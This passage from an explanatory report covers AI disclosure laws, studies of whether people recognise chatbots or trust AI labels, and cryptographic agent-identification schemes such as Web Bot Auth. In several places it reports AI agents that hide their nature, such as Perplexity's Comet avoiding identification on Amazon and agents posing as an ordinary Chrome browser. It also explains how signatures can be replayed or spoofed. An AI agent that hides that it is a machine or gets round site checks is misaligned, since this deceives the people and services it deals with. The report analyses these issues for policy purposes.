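| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Unless the AI is obvious | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of deepfakes, or of AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | For text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | The same fines |
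| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell something or influence a vote | Before liability arises | No private right to sue under the law itself |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, or if the operator knows that the user is a minor | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 in damages |
| China's labelling rules | Those responsible for AI-generated content | Whenever content is AI-generated | Penalties for removing labels or applying them to human work |

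Mondaq adds that regulators and private plaintiffs may try to enforce California's bot law indirectly, through the state's law on unfair competition.

### What falls outside them

Article 50(1) protects people, and the European Commission excludes exchanges between machines when the output isn't meant to reach a person. An agent that emails a hotel's receptionist has to disclose that it is an AI, but one that clicks through an automated checkout probably doesn't. The rule therefore doesn't cover most of the mistakes that websites make about their visitors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also notes that the person who needs the notice, such as the recipient of an agent's email, is often not the agent's user.

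The duty to disclose also doesn't apply if a human passes the message on. If an employee reads an AI draft and sends it, the recipient is dealing with the employee. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly used AI this way, to write or translate messages that a person then sent, so their victims would have received no notice even if the scammers had followed the rule.

Someone who posts a deepfake on social media for purely personal reasons has no duty under the Act to label it, although the company that made the tool must still mark the file. A platform that only hosts the post has no duty either, but the Commission encourages it to preserve labels that others have added.

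A separate exemption covers AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell a speaking machine from a human, which a notice would ruin. An undisclosed field experiment like the one on Reddit might also qualify, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. Police may use undercover AI agents if a law authorises it.

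### When the AI is "obvious"

Article 50(1) requires no notice if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception is sensible because people playing a single-player game, for example, already know that their opponent is a computer. People could also learn to ignore notices if they see too many, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

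California's SB 243 reverses the default, requiring notice only if a reasonable person would be misled or the operator knows that the user is a minor. If one in five users took a chatbot for a human, the operator could argue in California that a reasonable person wouldn't be misled, because four in five users weren't. That argument would probably fail in Europe, where the Commission limits the exception to disclosure to cases with "almost no doubt left". The Commission also denies the exception to systems open to the general public if children, elderly people or others less familiar with AI might not recognise the machine.

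The experiments support a strict reading of disclosure rules. Judges in the three-party Turing tests picked even ELIZA as the human in about a fifth of rounds, and listeners in Li and colleagues' study mistook the least convincing speech system for a person 7% of the time. A helpline customer has less reason than those listeners did to listen for signs of a machine.

Whether people can tell that a chatbot is an AI also depends on how the model is set up. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human twice as often when it had a persona. A provider might therefore be right that its chatbot is obviously artificial, but that may no longer be true after a customer gives it a first name, a photograph and a chatty style.

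A company could test the claim by letting people from its intended audience use the product without a notice and asking them afterwards what they had been talking to. To show that fewer than 1% are fooled, it would again need about 300 independent users, none of whom were mistaken. If the audience includes many older people, the company should test a large enough group of them separately. Without such a test, the judgement rests with a company that may benefit from leaving the notice out.

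### Whether people believe a notice

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) analysed the answers of 1,060 American adults who took part in an October 2026 study of how people perceive gender in chatbots. Each participant had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The models had instructions to write like a real person and stay in character, but the researchers told participants from the start that their partners were AI agents, and repeated this in the chat window. The researchers then asked participants what they thought their partner had been.

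| Answer | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent | 956 | 90.2% |
| Cannot tell | 81 | 7.6% |
| A human | 23 | 2.2% |

Players in *Human or Not*, who got no notice, mistook 40% of the bots for humans. The difference from the 2026 study is so large that the notice probably explains much of it. But the two experiments used different models, chat lengths and questions, and *Human or Not* players could not answer "cannot tell". Everyone in the 2026 study received the notice, so it can't show what the same people would have believed without one. Fadaei and colleagues varied the description of the partner in a pilot with 53 usable participants, but they used the pilot to plan the size of the main study, where they kept only the AI description.

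The notice was also stronger than most people would see in practice. Participants read it in the instructions and could see it during every chat, whereas the Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Even so, 112 participants, or 11%, could not correctly recall how the study had described their partner. People who skip past a banner to complain about a late parcel would probably remember the notice less well. A better experiment would randomly assign customers of a real service to receive no notice, one notice or a permanent label, then ask them all what they had been talking to.

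Knowing that a message came from AI does not necessarily make people resist it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans and reported the result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Labels on the r/changemyview comments might therefore have corrected members' beliefs about who was writing without changing how many were persuaded. But labels would still have let members who didn't want to argue with a machine scroll past, a choice the survey participants didn't have.

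### What labels do to trust

An AI label shows where something came from, not whether it is true, but people often treat it as a warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this by showing a representative sample of British adults an article, half with an AI label and half without. The label made the article seem less accurate, but its other effects were limited. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. A newspaper that used AI for one paragraph could therefore lose as much trust as one that automated everything.

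Labels can also increase trust in false information. The Debrief reports on an experiment in which more than 400 people judged science posts on social media. The AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. Other experiments have found no effect on credibility, so the result probably depends on the subject, the label's wording and what readers already think of AI.

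A mistaken AI label can make people trust a person less. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which everyone saw the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Participants who were told that AI had written the profiles trusted the hosts less, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The internet is such a mixture, so a host whose profile was wrongly labeled as AI could lose bookings. Honest companies lose trust in the same way when they comply with disclosure rules, while less honest competitors avoid that loss.

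Labels can also affect how people judge the unlabeled images around them. In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 imitation Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

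Both labels lowered the ratings of labelled AI images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this increase the "implied authenticity effect". People who see that some images have labels seem to infer that the rest are genuine.

Extra belief in unlabelled images is harmful only when the images are fake, and the evidence for the effect on fakes is weak. Ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differed. If the 0.011 is correct, unlabelled fakes would have to outnumber labelled ones by about eight to one before the extra belief in them outweighed the extra doubt about the labelled ones. That calculation assumes the effect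 stays the same however many images carry labels, which nobody has tested. Participants also judged whether an event had happened, which is not quite the same as judging whether a machine made the picture.

Some of the effect may be good reasoning. If a forum has 1,000 accounts, 200 of them AI agents, and 150 of the agents disclose themselves, then 50 of the 850 unlabelled accounts are agents. The chance that an unlabelled account is an agent has fallen from 20% to about 6%, so members are right to trust it more. They would be wrong to assume that every agent has disclosed itself. If only 20 agents did so, the chance would still be about 18%, and members would have little reason to trust unlabelled accounts more than before.

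### Who discloses now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is AI. Several companies that sell tools for building business agents leave disclosure to their customers. Seven of the 30 agents have stable, published technical details that websites can use to recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

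Staufer and colleagues read documents and wrote to the developers but did not test how the agents behaved, so their finding does not mean that 70% of agents hide what they are. Some agents may disclose that they are AI even if this is not documented, and others may not behave as documented. The Index also stops at the end of 2025, seven months before Article 50 took effect. Repeating the survey now, with tests, would be a good way to find out whether the law has changed anything.

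Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. This is a fair description of small sites that rely on free tools, but it is too strong as a general claim because Wang and colleagues' trained detector performed well in the laboratory.

The Index records one dispute about disclosure, in which Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's website. As a large company, Amazon had the staff to notice this and the money to sue, but a person who receives a message from an undisclosed agent usually lacks these resources.

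The EU's rule had been enforceable for only four months by December 2026, which left little time for cases. Even a long list of fines would be hard to interpret, because the number of fines depends on how many violators the authorities find as well as how many there are.

### The operators a rule can't reach

A company has a financial reason to obey if the fine $F$, multiplied by the chance $q$ of getting caught, exceeds what it gains by hiding, $g$:

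$$qF > g.$$

If a company earned €1 million by hiding that its chatbot was an AI, and the fine were €15 million, it would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded about 7%. Someone running bots anonymously from another country may never pay a fine, even if caught. A fraudster who already risks prison has little reason to worry about a fine for not disclosing a bot.

To catch these operators, an authority needs to find agents that look human, and it has no better detectors than anyone else. Complaints don't solve this, because people complain only about agents they suspect. Where bots are rare, even the best detector in the DartPost experiment would mostly flag people, and an authority that warned every flagged account would be accusing those people of being undisclosed machines.

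*AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that if an attacker can fake an agent's identity, people can't tell which system they are dealing with. A disclosure notice naming a well-known company might then make the fraud more convincing.

### Why a rule can still help

The authority can test a company with a name and an address without using a detector. An inspector can sign up for the product, have it email a colleague, and check whether the email discloses that an AI agent sent it. The inspector knows that a machine sent the email, so there is no risk of accusing a human. The same method works for companion apps, customer service lines and shopping assistants, and it takes little work compared with finding hidden accounts on a social network.

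Liability is also easier to assign when the notice names someone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that an identifier for each agent could link the agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. The Commission's guidance that agents should say who they are acting for serves a similar purpose. A Chinese guide from 2026 calls for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

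A few companies could make a large difference, because nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes training models to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks, regardless of how a customer deploys them. Users could still enjoy talking to a fictional character, and could ask whether it was AI if they were in doubt. Article 50 does not expressly apply to the underlying models, though the Commission encourages their makers to build in such measures.

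The proposal helps only people who think to ask. People running an open model on their own computers could also easily remove the disclosure behavior. A denial would still be informative if most agents were honest. Suppose half of the strangers someone meets are agents, 80% of the agents admit it when asked, and every human denies being AI. A stranger who denies being AI then has a 17% chance of being an agent, compared with 50% before being asked.

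Disclosure also leaves fewer agents for people to find, but it doesn't stop people from suspecting one another. If members of the forum with 200 agents and 800 humans judged accounts about as well as *Human or Not* players judged their partners, they would catch 60% of the agents and wrongly suspect 24% of the humans.

| | No agents disclose | 150 agents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left to detect | 200 | 50 |
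| Agents taken for humans | 80 | 20 |
| Humans wrongly suspected | 192 | 192 |
| Suspected accounts that really are agents | 38% | 14% |

The rule prevents three-quarters of the false negatives and none of the false positives. It also makes members' suspicions less reliable, just as a classifier's flags become less reliable when some agents identify themselves. Fewer people would be falsely suspected only if members noticed that undisclosed agents had become rarer and grew less suspicious of unlabelled accounts. Real photographs received higher ratings in the German experiment, which suggests that some people might do this, but members of a forum where "bot" is already an insult may be slower to change.

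## What agent identification can and cannot show

Agent identification schemes give a website's software a cryptographic signature to check, whereas it can't do much with a disclosure notice written for people. If the signature is valid, the site is very unlikely to mistake the agent for a human or for another company's agent. A missing signature shows little, because the visitor may be a human, an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or an agent working inside the user's own browser.

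### How Web Bot Auth works

Bots have usually identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program, or by publishing their IP addresses. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and Meunier and Major point out that an agent that controls Chrome may have to send Chrome's string for pages to display properly. Addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, considers a list of approved addresses out of date a week after someone writes it.

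Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature that nobody can produce without a secret key:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed location on its own website.
2. Before each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few facts. These include the name of the site it is visiting, the web address that leads to its public key, and the time at which the signature expires.
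3. The agent sends the signature along with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later visits, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered a signed part or used a different private key.

Many sites leave the last step to a company such as Cloudflare that handles their traffic.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the right private key signed those facts. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that the site should allow the request. A scammer could register a web address that resembles OpenAI's and send valid signatures from it, so a site has to check whose signature it has received as well as whether it is valid. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a site can know who is making a request without knowing whether to allow it.

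One bot can still impersonate another by using an intercepted signature or a leaked private key. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. An operator whose private key leaks can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will accept signatures made with the leaked key until they refresh their copies of the public key. In the draft standard's example, that could take a day.

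A site can also misidentify an agent if it checks signatures carelessly. Suppose an impostor publishes a public key on its own website and a shop saves a copy without recording where it came from. The impostor could then sign a request with the matching private key while giving OpenAI's address. The shop would find the key in its records and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the shop never looked at OpenAI's keys. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

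None of these failures makes an ordinary human visitor look like a bot. A person could look like one if they take over an agent's cloud browser, for example to type a password, and the browser keeps signing its requests.

### Agents that act for someone else

Cloudflare has long kept a list of "verified bots", such as search crawlers, which work for the companies that run them. In August 2025 it added a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that mostly take instructions from end users. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Lee's *The age of agents*.

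The company that supplies the browser usually signs these agents' requests. A signature from Browserbase, which provides cloud browsers for other companies' AI products, identifies Browserbase, not the person who sent the agent. Cloudflare treats its own products the same way. Its Browser Rendering service can't be a verified bot because customers direct it, but its URL Scanner, which uses that service, can be one because it has its own signature and a single operator.

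This causes trouble when many people use the same agent. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 users on a site are abusive and the site can identify only the agent, it has to either tolerate those 20 or turn away the other 9,980 as well. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this inability to see individual users. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act against one account behind a shared agent.

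Giving each user a separate code would spare the other 9,980, but it could also make people easier to track, especially if each person's code were the same on every site. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a signing key to an individual.

Payment networks need to know which agent is shopping before they let it use a card. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay. Both systems use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and Rabobank have since completed the first agent-initiated card payment in the Netherlands.

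### Who signs in late 2026

Several large companies already sign some of their agents' requests:

| Agent or service | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Its requests to websites |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, in what Google calls an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Browser traffic, with one key for the whole service |
| Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | A small but growing number of requests since about 12 October 2026 |

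*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has begun signing some requests from Muse, an agent that browses and shops from cloud servers and had not previously identified itself. Meta did not announce the change. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, noticed it in web traffic. He saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta and concluded that sites still need browser fingerprinting to detect the rest.

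Segura gave no percentage, and there seems to be no public figure for the share of all agent traffic that carries a signature. A company like Cloudflare could count the signed requests, but to calculate the share it would also need to know how many unsigned requests come from agents. It would have to estimate that number with its detector, and any agents that passed as human would make the signed share look too high.

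The rate of impersonation is just as hard to find. A site could count the requests that use a company's name but lack its signature. This works only if the company signs all its requests, because otherwise the count would include genuine ones.

| Share of genuine requests the company signs | Share of unsigned requests that are fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

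If a company signs a tenth of its requests, sites have little reason to reject the unsigned ones. Google therefore tells sites to keep checking addresses by default and to treat signatures as extra evidence. Google would protect its agent much better against impostors if it signed every request and told sites that it did.

The standard is behind schedule. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025), which announced the Web Bot Auth working group, set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications for approval. At a meeting in November 2025, several engineers asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs set aside the detailed proposals to discuss it. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026 but had not yet sent it for approval. By November, a new coalition was preparing to take further work on agent identity to the IETF, but its members had not been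 named publicly.

### What a missing signature shows

If humans never sign and a share $s$ of agents do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by $1-s$. With base rate $b$, the odds for an unsigned visitor are

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{unsigned})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{unsigned})} = (1-s)\,\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

| Share of agents that sign | Agents among unsigned visitors, if 1% of all visitors are agents | The same, if 50% are agents |
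|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.20% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

When few agents sign, a missing signature hardly changes the odds that a visitor is human. Meunier and Major write that a site seeing no signature "has learned nothing about the sender", which is nearly true in the first row. In the last row, a missing signature is strong evidence that the visitor is human. A missing personhood credential has the opposite effect, making a visitor more likely to be a machine.

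When some agents sign their requests, an unsigned visitor can be more likely than the average visitor to be human, and also more likely to be the kind of agent a site worries about. Suppose a ticket shop's 100,000 visitors include 50,000 humans, 45,000 shopping assistants and 5,000 resellers' bots. If every assistant signs and no reseller's bot does, humans make up 91% of unsigned visitors, compared with 50% of all visitors, and resellers' bots make up 9%, compared with 5%.

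The website can't solve this by turning away every visitor without a signature, since that would exclude all 50,000 people. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, proposes "No signature, no entry" among other checks. That would work at a separate entrance for agents, but not on a website that people use too.

Loosemore recognises that many agents won't use a separate entrance. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own browser, whether the customer or the assistant is clicking.

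Perplexity could in principle sign the assistant's requests. But if it put a private key on every user's computer, someone could extract the key and use it elsewhere. Signing each request on its own servers would be safer, but would take more work and could slow the browser down.

For these agents, Loosemore recommends controlling the action instead of trying to identify who is clicking. A service could set a spending cap, ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase, send a receipt and offer a way to undo it. These measures would reduce the harm from a false negative but wouldn't make one less likely. They would also protect customers from their own mistakes, and a person wrongly suspected of being an agent would only have to confirm the purchase.

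### Why an agent might stay unsigned

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The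 Ninth Circuit appeals court later suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win because it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They reached the same conclusion under California law and sent the case back to the district court (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*).

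The case is not over. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rules for AI agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group that had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in supporting Perplexity's side, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

The ruling weakens one legal threat against agents that don't identify themselves, but it doesn't make Comet's visits human in every sense. Amazon also argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers. A customer may legally be the one accessing the store even though no person sees the ads, so Amazon could correctly count the same visit as a human purchase and a machine's ad view.

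Whether an agent benefits from signing depends on how a site would treat it without a signature. Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 rejected agents in their own default browsers but accepted nearly all of them in an established Chrome browser. On a site with that check, an agent in its default browser loses nothing by signing, while an agent in the user's own Chrome gains little because it already gets in nearly every time.

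This may explain why most of the agents known to sign run in the cloud. If so, better detection would encourage more agents to sign, but only on sites that admit signed agents. A shop that blocks every agent it can identify gives them all a reason to look human. It could instead encourage signing by letting signed agents browse freely and restricting only what they can buy.

### Proving something without giving a name

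If an agent proves that it meets some condition without revealing which company provides it, a site can't single out that company's agent for blocking. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) distinguishes this kind of proof from naming the provider and from logging in to a user's account.

Privacy Pass, the technology behind the tokens Cloudflare already accepts, is one way to show that a visitor has been approved without revealing who they are. In one version, the visitor's device generates a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer. The issuer checks the visitor, perhaps with a CAPTCHA, and signs the disguised number. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. When the visitor presents the number and signature to a website as a token, the site can verify that the issuer signed it, but even the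 issuer can't tell which visitor it came from.

A token can let its holder skip another CAPTCHA or run one search on a search engine that allows a fixed number, but it doesn't show whether a human or an agent is using it. A person could solve the CAPTCHA and let an agent use the token. A site that took the issuer's approval as proof of a human would then mistake the agent for a human, which is a false negative.

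Rescorla and Barnes designed Anonymous Bot Authentication for bots that visit many sites. A bot's operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company, owning a domain name or paying $100. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has an endorsement from that anchor and has not already used it there during the current period. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that allows the bot a limited number of requests.

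The site can enforce the limit without linking a bot's visits to one another. According to the draft, this could make attempts to log in with stolen passwords harder to detect. Sites could still use IP addresses and fingerprints to detect them, but doing so could also undo some of the anonymity.

The limit depends on how well the anchor detects repeat registrations. Suppose an anchor charges $100 per registration and a site allows each credential 1,000 requests a day. Unless the anchor noticed, an operator could make 100,000 requests a day by registering 100 times for $10,000. The cost might deter a hobbyist but not a large AI company.

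These credentials would separate bots from humans only if anchors registered nothing but bots. If the same anchor also served people, and sites treated both alike, the arrangement would protect privacy better, but a credential would not show whether a visitor was a bot or a human. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as early work that has not had much security analysis. In July 2026, the IETF scheduled 40 minutes for it, as much as for the signature draft (IETF, 2026).

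### Who decides which agents are welcome

Any operator can publish a key and start signing, but a signature from an unknown operator may not get its agent past a site's defences. Cloudflare counts a bot as verified only if its operator applies, follows Cloudflare's policy and generates enough traffic, and it removes bots that become inactive. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects to Cloudflare deciding who gets its widely trusted label.

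A new agent could have trouble meeting the minimum traffic requirement if sites keep blocking it. Agent Community acknowledges that this requirement and vetting keep the label reliable for Cloudflare's customers. It proposes a neutral directory, support for more signature methods, and standard ways for agents to state their purpose and accept a site's terms.

Similar worries came up at the November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor said that if the developers of bots and detectors kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the proposal might mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites cared about a bot's identity itself or were using it as a poor proxy for behaviour. Meunier had said earlier that the proposal was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet, since their traffic differs from people's.

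The design partly supports that aim. A site can check a bot's signature without asking Cloudflare or having an earlier relationship with the bot. The working group is also chartered to avoid creating bottlenecks and to address effects on the openness of the web. But an open standard can't make sites trust an unfamiliar name, and many small sites will probably accept whatever list their security provider supplies. Cloudflare's list matters more than most because so many sites use its network.

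Several competing lists would reduce that power. A list can consist of only the addresses where operators publish their keys, so a browser maker, a consumer group or a rival security company could compile one fairly easily. Anonymous credentials would also help by preventing a site from favouring one of an anchor's members over another. But a large network could run its own anchor and refuse to register the bots it disliked.

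Neither remedy helps a bot that can do its job only if nobody recognises it. Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see, which works only if the shop mistakes it for an ordinary customer. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices.
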